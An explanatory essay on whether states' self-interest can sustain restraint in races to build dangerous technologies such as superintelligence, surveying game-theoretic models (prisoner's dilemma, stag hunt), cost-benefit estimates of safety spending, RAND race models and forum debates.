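# Can international coordination rely on state prudence in races to develop dangerous technologies?

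## What it would mean to rely on prudence

The prudence assumption is the claim that states will restrain a dangerous technology because restraint serves each of them. It belongs to an old debate about how countries with no government above them manage to keep agreements. It comes up with any technology that could injure the country that builds it along with everyone else, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, lately, superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If the claim is true, rivals can sign and keep a treaty without goodwill. The philosopher Toby Ord expresses this hope in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, in a sentence that Sixsmith quotes in *On The Precipice*. Ord grants that nations seldom act for the good of all humankind, but writes that joint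 action can get round this by "replacing a reliance on countries' altruism with a reliance on their prudence."

### Two states and a pact

In *Morality and Advantage*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1967) describes two nations, A and B, that have opposed interests and are in an arms race. Both have the latest weapons and know that a full-scale war would be a disaster for each of them, so they sign a disarmament pact. Each signs out of self-interest. A expects to gain from B's disarmament and agrees to disarm in exchange for it.

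If B can see what A does, A keeps the pact, because it can foresee that a violation would lead B to violate in turn and restart the arms race. If B cannot see, A can cheat and lose nothing by it, and the same is true of B. Gauthier concludes that prudent nations "will adhere openly and violate secretly", so they miss part of what the pact could have given them. Each therefore has a selfish reason to make its own violations easy to detect, since this keeps the other side from cheating. Gauthier adds that making violations easy to detect may not always be possible.

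Prudence means acting on one's own long-term interest, without giving weight to the interests of others. It differs from pursuing whatever benefits one most today, which Gauthier calls immediate interest. Immediate interest would have led A to break the pact even in plain view. Altruism means accepting a loss to benefit other states, other people or later generations. An altruistic A might disarm even in secret. Later generations matter here because a catastrophe would harm them more than it would harm any government now in office. In remarks that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the minister Andrew Leigh gave this as one of two reasons to expect too little spending against extinction risk, the other being that protection is a global public good.

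### Why a common interest is not enough

The standard picture of self-interest gone wrong comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay on population growth that opens with the nuclear arms race. In a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

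Whether self-interest prevents damage depends on how many people share it. Suppose an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 3 in total. Among ten herdsmen, each bears 0.3 of that damage, so each gains by adding an animal. But when all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 3. With only two herdsmen, each bears 1.5, which is more than the animal earns, so self-interest keeps both from adding one. Much of the appeal of the prudence assumption comes from cases like the second, where the parties are few and the harm is large.

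Hardin did not trust conscience as a remedy, because people who ignore an appeal to hold back do better than people who heed it. Those who hear the appeal suspect as much, and expect others to condemn them publicly if they refuse but privately think them simpletons if they comply. Hardin's answer was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters. States cannot easily copy this because they have no authority above them. But ruin is not certain without coercion. *Tragedy of the Commons*, an entry in the University of Texas glossary Ethics Unwrapped, points to Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for studying how communities often work together voluntarily to preserve a shared resource, though villagers on one pasture can watch each other more easily than two armies can.

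The economist Mancur Olson generalized the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested people in a large group will not pursue an interest they all share, even if they agree completely on the goal and the method, unless someone forces them or offers each a separate reward. All the firms in a competitive industry want a high price, yet each gains by selling more, which pushes the price down. Taxes are Olson's best evidence. Despite the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

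This rests on the idea of a public good, which Olson defines as a good that cannot feasibly be kept from the rest of a group once one member has it. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of the book of the same name, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light reaches every ship, including those whose owners did not pay for it. Countries that do nothing to prevent a worldwide catastrophe likewise benefit when others prevent it.

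Olson made a partial exception for small groups. Their members may provide some of the good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for all of them, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. With two parties, the free-rider problem can disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that if the two can settle whether to act together, neither can ride free unless the other is in effect an altruist. Two great powers bargaining over a technology that only they can build are therefore a much easier case than twenty states that can all build it.

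### What one state can supply and what one state can spoil

Public goods also differ in how many states it takes to provide them. The economist Scott Barrett sorted them on this basis in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and Grace (2016) applies his scheme to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*.

Some goods need only a single best effort. One capable country could deflect an asteroid, and it would gain enough from surviving to pay the full cost itself, so prudence should be enough, apart from some haggling over the cost. For weakest-link goods, the state that does least sets the level for everyone. Barrett's examples include eradicating a disease and securing nuclear materials. Aggregate-effort goods, such as a stable climate or the ozone layer, depend on the total of what all countries do. Common technical standards need coordination but little enforcement. Barrett gives a separate class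 to mutual restraint, where the good consists in states not doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. Restraint needs no shared budget, but it is hard to enforce.

Grace's application divides AI safety into two problems. Learning how to make a superintelligence safe is a single-best-effort good, and some government would probably try to supply it if there were no race. Preventing any one country from seizing the benefits for itself requires mutual restraint, and fear of this could start a race in which countries put speed before safety. A ban on a technology that could ruin everyone also has the weakness of a weakest-link good, because forty careful states get little protection if a forty-first builds it and loses control.

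This sorting helps to settle a small dispute in the forum thread *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*. One participant compares protection against human extinction to a lighthouse, and another replies that risky behaviour is the resource, which people use up as they would a pasture. The lighthouse comparison fits paying for protection, while the pasture comparison fits holding back from risky behaviour, which is mostly what the prudence assumption is about.

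### Four games

Whether two prudent states hold back depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) sets out the standard rankings in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, and a simple version of the case of A and B can produce all of them. Suppose the new weapon endangers its own maker. Each state that builds it causes a harm of 2 to both states. A state that builds alone also wins a prize, and the one left behind suffers a further loss. If both build, neither gets ahead and each ends at −4. If both hold back, each ends at 0. Only the prize and the loss change between the tables below, which list A's score first.

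With a prize of 3 and a loss of 3, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (1 rather than 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−4 rather than −5). The same is true for B, so prudence alone leads to a race in which both get −4 when they could have had 0. Both building is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. Gauthier's visible pact offers a way out, because a state that expects the other to respond to cheating by building is choosing between 0 and −4. But the response has to come in time. If the first state to finish gains a lead that nobody can undo, a threat to start building again deters very little.

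Now cut the prize to 1 and leave the loss at 3. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a rabbit:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria. Two equally prudent states can end up in either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

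A prize of 3 with a loss of only 1 gives chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Here each state wants to build if the other will not, and to hold back if the other will. In both stable outcomes, exactly one state builds. Prudence prevents the worst result, but the technology still gets built, and each state has a reason to look reckless so that the other holds back.

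When the prize and the loss are both 1, the game is harmony:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other does. Prudence secures restraint without trust, inspectors or even a treaty.

The four tables differ in whether the harm a state adds by building exceeds the prize and the loss. They do not differ in the size of the disaster, since a race leaves both states at −4 in every table. Formal race models use probabilities of winning and of catastrophe instead of these scores, but their results depend on much the same comparison.

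The scores are open to argument. Realists, the pessimistic school of international relations, hold that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with their partners. The forum essay *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* explains why this hinders arms control. In the tables, this concern would raise both the prize and the loss and push the game towards the prisoner's dilemma. Constructivists, whom the essay also covers, reply that ideas and norms shape what a state takes its interest to be, so the scores can change.

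Oye warns anyone using these games to interpret history that states in a race may prefer racing to any agreement, a situation called deadlock, and that states that cooperate may never have been tempted to do anything else. A treaty that everyone kept is therefore weak evidence that prudence can overcome a strong temptation.

### The security dilemma

Even states that want only to be left alone can decide to race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argues that this happens because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Jervis thinks the strongest pressure to race is the fear of being the only one to hold back. In the stag hunt above, holding back is the better choice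 only if a state thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one half. If the loss from being left behind rises from 3 to 10, that chance must exceed eight in nine. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how large this loss would be: opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe. Jervis argues that states can ease the dilemma through inspection and by splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. Neither measure removes the worry that a new leader will want something else.

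### The five conditions

Prudence produces restraint only if five conditions all hold, and each can fail even when the others are met.

1. The state must believe in the danger. Belief can fail because experts disagree, or because the people who profit from a technology are slow to accept that it does harm, as smokers and tobacco workers once were.
2. It must be exposed to the danger. Leaders who expect the damage to fall mostly on other countries, or on people not yet born, have little selfish reason to prevent it.
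3. It must give the danger more weight than winning. A government that sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as ruin may prudently gamble on getting there first.
4. It must have assurance about its rivals. Harmony does without this condition, but in a stag hunt a state that cannot rule out a secret programme may race even though it would much rather not.
5. It must have control over its own companies and agencies. A firm or a weapons laboratory may build what the government has decided against, because it would keep most of the prize and bear only a sliver of the harm.

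## How much safety a state would buy for itself

Leaving rivals aside for now, two sets of estimates for the United States suggest that a government that cared only about its own living citizens would pay far more to avoid a catastrophe than the country spends now. If so, funding for safety does not have to depend on altruism toward foreigners or people not yet born.

### The price of a small risk

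Both start from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists estimate it from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $1,420 a year for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, ten thousand of them together receive $14.2 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives this same value for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

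Now take a danger that would kill everyone in the country, and a measure that cuts its probability by one in a thousand. Among 340 million people this prevents 340,000 deaths on average, so its value is

0.001 × 340,000,000 × $14,200,000 ≈ $4.8 trillion.

That comes to $14,200 a person, or about two months of US GDP. The government can think the disaster unlikely, as long as it believes the measure lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points.

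The calculation has limits. If the benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year cuts it to about $2.5 trillion. The price also holds only for small risks, since it implies that each person would pay $710,000 to remove a 5% risk, which most people could never do. And a government can decline to use such figures. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives that its new clean air rules save, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency called its past estimates too uncertain.

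### A package for $400 billion

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives the fullest version of the argument. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take most of their risk estimates from Toby Ord. The estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe on this definition kills at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

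Shulman and Thornley then list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion in total over a decade. These include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They assume that the whole package lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. The benefit is $646 billion even with each life valued at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and a 7% discount rate over the full ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

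The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call that a low bar and find it plausible that the package meets it. But nobody has measured the cut, and on their cautious figures the package costs more than it is worth if the true cut is below about 0.06 points. The pandemic measures have firmer support. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost, even if one ignores the risk of extinction.

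Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower the risk of a permanent collapse by almost as much as a policy devoted to future generations. On their account, altruism would mostly add refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild civilization, since these do little for anyone alive today. They also think voters would accept the cost-benefit policy, whereas no democratic government could keep imposing extreme sacrifices on the living for the sake of people who may never exist.

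### How much of GDP?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a selfish population should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. He motivates the question with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

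In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, usually ten years, everyone either dies or is out of danger. Spending on safety lowers the chance of death, but it leaves less to consume, and each further dollar given up hurts more than the last. The best amount is the point at which one more dollar of safety is worth exactly what it costs in lost consumption. Jones writes this as

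s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is worth $10 million, V is about 180. With a δ of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

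The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. Jones ran it 10 million times, drawing each uncertain number at random and giving every value in its range an equal chance:

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
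| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

At the central values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across all the runs, the best level averages 8.1%, and spending at least 1% is justified in 65% of them. These figures leave out any benefit to future generations.

In 33% of the runs, however, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar spent on safety brings less than a dollar of benefit. A rough test is to multiply the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove by the number of years of spending and by the value of removing that risk, measured in years of income. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. At the central values it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, but it falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if money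 is only a fifth as effective. Even a perfectly prudent government should therefore spend nothing on safety if it thinks the danger is slight or that nobody knows how to reduce it.

The least certain part is how effective the money would be. Giving equal weight to nearly every possible value expresses ignorance, and the 65% figure depends on that choice. But the range for the risk is low compared with the 5% or 10% that the median researcher gave in the survey Jones cites. When the range extends to 10%, average spending rises to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending falls to 13%.

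Altruism makes more difference here than it does for Shulman and Thornley. If the typical American also values one future generation the size of the present one, the best amount at the central values rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, so the selfish amount is a little over half of what this quite modest altruism would justify.

A more serious limitation for the prudence assumption is that Jones takes it as given that AI will be built and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The paper also summarizes Jones's earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. Placing a high value on life justifies spending on safety, but it also makes longer lives through better medicine very attractive. A selfish country could follow both results by spending heavily on safety research and building the technology anyway.

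### What governments have paid

States spend far less on safety than prudence seems to recommend. Asteroid defence should be an easy case for prudence, because it is a single-best-effort good. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on generous assumptions, to reduce by 12 in a million the ten-year chance of an asteroid collision that would wipe out its population. That is about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of Chevalier's benchmark of $7.5 million. At that price, the one-in-a-thousand cut in risk worked out above would be worth $255 billion instead of $4.8 trillion.

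The shortfall is large, even though the asteroid figures are rough, as Chevalier says, and the 2022 deflection test may have done better than its planners expected. Voters do not seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Perhaps people find it hard to judge whether a government is doing enough about a very unlikely event. Free-riding may also contribute. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Protection is worth no less to Americans when it also covers foreigners, but it then gives every country a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

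Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a different explanation in *The Paradox of Doom*. People care less about later rewards when they may not live to enjoy them. The risk of their own death has less of this effect on parents, because their children may live to benefit, but extinction would kill the children too. So when people think extinction has become more likely, they become more impatient and less willing to invest in anything with later benefits, including preventing extinction.

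If the risk is 1% a year, this impatience takes about a tenth off the value of a benefit ten years away, which is too little to overturn the estimates above. Growiec and Prettner also derive the effect for a risk that stays constant. When spending can reduce the risk, a greater danger makes that spending more valuable, and in Jones's model doubling the danger raises the optimal amount from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. Impatience is more of a problem for a country that faces several dangers and can reduce only one of them.

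### Part of the harm, most of the prize

Even when a state is only buying protection, it has less reason to pay than the world as a whole does. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone, but a coalition that split the bill would gain more than it spent.

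The gap matters more when a state has to give something up. Suppose a new technology adds one chance in a thousand of killing everyone on Earth. If the United States counts only its own people, it should accept this risk for a prize worth more than $4.8 trillion. But about 8 billion people share the risk, and their expected loss is about $114 trillion if each life is valued at the American figure. Estimates of the value of a life are lower in poorer places (European estimates are about half the American ones, according to Chevalier), which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A prudent American government would therefore go ahead for a prize of $5 trillion, even though the expected cost to the world is many times as much.

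Let a be the share of the total benefits that a state keeps, and h its share of the total harm. The state will accept up to a/h times the risk that a government responsible for everyone would accept. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would bear about 4% of a harm spread evenly across them. If it kept half of the benefits, it would accept more than twelve times as much risk as that government would. If it kept only 4% of them, its own interest would match the world's. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the total harm.

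### Do developers already bear enough of the harm?

Two people argued about a similar question in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The argument began with Sharpe's post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the smartest people at nearly everything. Sharpe wrote that everyone might privately think it mad to race towards AGI without guarantees of safety, and still not want to be the one who urges caution while others surge ahead.

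Matthew Barnett replied that this is not a tragedy of the commons. A factory that dumps waste in a river can leave the damage to people downstream, but extinction would also kill an AI company's founders, staff and investors and make their shares worthless. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also reach nearly everyone. In the ratio above, Barnett thinks that a and h are close. On this view, companies appear to race because they estimate the danger to be lower or the benefits to be higher than their critics do. A treaty that solved a coordination problem would not settle this disagreement about facts and forecasts.

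In reply, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit chapter, accepts that AI is worth building eventually and does not want a permanent ban. But he thinks company heads who expect to build AGI would like to take a year or two for safety work first if they had no competitors. Because they do, being slightly ahead can mean enormous profits instead of bankruptcy, and some of them also fear what a rival would do with so much power. For states, the prize is power over other states. A party that races is also responsible only for the risk it adds to the risk its rivals are already taking. If two laboratories would each build a system with a 5% chance of disaster and one of them stops, it loses the prize, but most of the danger remains because the other still builds its system.

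Barnett conceded that competition speeds up development and leads companies to take more risk. But he doubted that it makes development much faster than would be best for society, since export controls and regulation slow it down. He also argued that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but could not do so alone, they would lobby for international limits, and he knew of none that did. That is a fair test, though a company might also keep quiet because it expected lobbying to fail or to frighten its investors.

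Barnett's argument is weak where it relies on developers sharing the danger. At $14.2 million a life, a founder who counts only their own survival should accept one chance in a thousand of dying for $14,200. If the founder's life were worth a thousand times as much, the price would be $14.2 million, which is still small beside the fortune that a leading AI company can bring. The disaster would kill everyone in the company, but also billions of people whose deaths this calculation leaves out. Barnett's argument about the benefits is stronger. If the gains spread as widely as the harm, racing would bring little advantage. Most of the dispute is about whether AI will mainly produce cures and cheap goods for everyone or a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Researchers have since built formal models of competing firms' incentives, including one that UChicago Harris (2026) announced in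 June.

Even if Barnett is right that the parties differ only in what they believe, the case for relying on prudence is not much stronger. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, those who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. If any one of ten developers can cause the disaster, the most optimistic one sets the risk for all of them. Barnett replied that this is a problem only if the project is in fact bad, and that giving cautious people a veto can likewise block good projects.

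In the comments on Sharpe's post, Shulman wrote that the US and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building an AI that might overthrow them, if they took that danger seriously and made it a priority. But each would have to be much more convinced of the danger to do so while the other was racing than if it had no rival. Shulman therefore favours an agreement between the two. He opposes an early pause by the United States alone because it would shrink the US lead and leave less time for safety work later, when it matters most. Another commenter, Larks, doubted that a pause must shrink the lead, because a rival that no longer feels chased might slow down as well, and one that had been copying the leader's models would have less to copy. Shulman agreed that both could happen but still expected the gap to close.

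## Models of two equal states

The agreement that Shulman wants between Washington and Beijing would last only if neither government preferred to continue development alone. Several researchers have modelled that choice. The simplest models give both states the same abilities and beliefs, so neither has a head start and their choices depend only on incentives.

### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organization RAND, have two states choose once, each without knowing the other's choice. A state can develop AGI carefully, or it can race, which means going faster by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get there first. Four numbers describe the situation (A and B no longer stand for Gauthier's two nations):

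- A is what the first state to reach AGI gains.
- B is the smaller gain of the other state, which adopts the technology later.
- x is the chance that a careful state still comes first against a rival that races. It is below one half. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the shared harm, which both suffer if either of them races. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

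If both states are careful, each expects (A + B)/2. A state that races alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. That is worth

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

but it also brings the harm c on both states. If g is larger than c, racing alone pays and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is smaller than c, it is a stag hunt.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so that g = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With a shared harm of 1, the expected scores are:

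| | State 2 is careful | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| State 1 races | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does (6.6 rather than 6, and 5 rather than 3.4), although both states would prefer 6 to 5. If the shared harm is 3, the scores change to:

| | State 2 is careful | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
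| State 1 races | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A state that races against a careful rival now gets 4.6, but it would get 6 if it were careful too, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

The good outcome in this model is fairly modest. AGI arrives whatever the states do, so mutual restraint means only that both build it carefully. A treaty banning AGI would require more of them, since each would also have to give up the chance of A.

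### How sure a state must be of its rival

Suppose a state thinks that its rival will be careful with probability q. If the rival is careful, the state does better by c − g when it is careful too. If the rival races, the state loses g by being careful. Care is therefore the better choice when

q(c − g) > (1 − q)g, which simplifies to q > g/c.

If the shared harm is 3, the state must be 1.6/3, or about 53%, sure of its rival. If the harm is 16, 10% is enough. If the harm is barely above 1.6, the state must be nearly certain. A state that fears the technology more therefore needs less trust in its rival.

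Prudence can't replace trust entirely in the RAND model, because the harm c is the same whether one state races or both do. If its rival races, a state that also races gains g without adding to the harm. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing, however large c is, so the model never produces the game of harmony, in which states hold back without any trust.

The result depends heavily on the fixed harm, which Abraham and colleagues list among their simplifications. If a second racer raised the harm from 3 to 5, two racing states would get 1 each. A careful state facing a racer would still get 1.4, so being careful would be better whatever its rival did. The model also subtracts the full harm from both states' payoffs when the careful state develops AGI first. If only a racer's AGI caused harm, a careful state would reduce the danger by sometimes winning, and with these numbers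 it should stay careful even against a racer once c exceeds 5.3. Whether a prudent state should join a race it cannot stop therefore depends on how much danger its own programme would add.

### A race over many rounds

AGI is unlikely to come from a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two states choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI arrives with probability t and the game ends. Until then, both states earn something from lesser AI systems.

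Suppose first that each state picks one policy and sticks to it. Let r be the extra amount that a state earns per round by being careful alongside a careful rival, compared with racing ahead of it. Mutual restraint is then stable if

g − c < r × (1 − t)/t.

The fraction (1 − t)/t is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. If t is 10%, that is nine rounds, so small differences in yearly income add up. With a shared harm of 1, racing alone brings a final net gain of 0.6, and careful development outweighs this if it earns 0.07 more per round. But r can also be negative, which means the racer earns more per round. With a shared harm of 3, restraint was stable in the single round, but it is no longer stable if the racer earns more than 0.16 extra per round. A state whose companies sell better products because they move faster could easily be in that position.

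Now let the states respond to each other. Both are careful until one of them races, and from then on both race for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If we ignore the interim earnings, a state that defects gains g only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise it ends up in an even race and has brought the harm on itself for nothing. The pact holds if

c > t × g.

With a shared harm of 1 and t at 10%, the temptation is 0.16 and the penalty is 1. The same values produced a prisoner's dilemma when the states chose only once. The threat is also believable, because a state prefers to race when its rival is racing.

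More generally, the pact holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives before the rival reacts is below c/g, here 62.5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the rival has nine rounds to notice and respond. If the chance is 70%, even an immediate response comes too late to sustain the pact. Abraham and colleagues' hopes therefore depend on verification, since a state cannot punish a violation it has not detected.

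*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a newer RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though both would grow most by cooperating. Repeated play makes this worse, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Root finds a possible way to cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The two papers differ on whether repetition helps, but in both, cooperation becomes easier as the shared harm grows.

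### How likely does disaster have to be?

The number c combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the two. It also changes the outcome when both states hold back, so that nobody builds superintelligence and both score 0.

If one state builds it and stays in control, that state gains W and the other loses as much. With probability p the builder loses control, and both states suffer doom, a loss of size D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than 0, and mutual restraint can hold, once

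p > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence offers no lesson for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that agreement is hopeless unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Under the formula, this is true only for a state that considers doom at most as bad as winning is good.

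Ash's fear of losing does not affect the threshold, which is found by comparing building alone with nobody building. A state loses in neither case. Crossing the threshold makes restraint possible but does not make it likely, because a state must also guess what its rival will do, and then the fear of losing matters. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. At a 20% chance, a state should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. Just above the threshold, at an 11% chance of doom, it has to be 90% sure even if losing is only as bad as winning is good.

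*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also mentions a lower threshold in a footnote. If the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, a state may prefer an even race to a world without superintelligence. Suppose losing is 40% as bad as winning is good, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. Below a 3.2% chance of doom, both states want the race, so there is nothing for a treaty to fix. This is close to Barnett's account of why companies race.

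Much depends on the ratio of D to W, which is far from obvious. A commenter on the essay notes that for an individual leader, building superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. For a state, the price of life used in the cost-benefit estimates gives a rough guide. At $14.2 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4,800 trillion. A ninth of that is $540 trillion, or some eighteen years of US GDP, so a government that expected to gain more than this from winning would prefer restraint only if the chance of doom were above 10%. This rough estimate suggests that 10% is a more natural threshold than 1% for a government that expects AI to transform its economy.

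### The case that racing defeats itself

Advocates of a race to superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both ideas and argues that they imply racing is extremely dangerous for the racer.

If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear power, a nuclear power that is falling behind has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. A system that can overwhelm any army can also overwhelm its maker's army if the maker loses control of it. Control would be harder to achieve because only a very sudden leap in ability would keep rivals from catching up, and a sudden leap leaves little time for safety work. Even a system that obeys its owners would enable a handful of people to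 overthrow their own government, which undermines the argument that the United States must win to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. But they also describe a case in which a prudent state races. In this case, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because building carries the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one.

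The scores they use to illustrate the trust dilemma favor holding back much more strongly. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than about 11%. Both cases are stag hunts, but they differ in how much a state values a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, compared with the danger of being left behind. An argument for relying on prudence therefore has to establish how states weigh these outcomes, as well as show that the race is a stag hunt.

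Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same game in three steps, starting from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of a race. They intend the scores to show only how a state ranks the outcomes:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
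| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of a race do not change the game, because a state that races alone still gets 4 rather than 3, though one could object that racing alone is also dangerous and should score lower. Doubts about the prize remove the temptation by making racing alone and joint restraint equally good. The benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and less risk of war, then make restraint clearly better.

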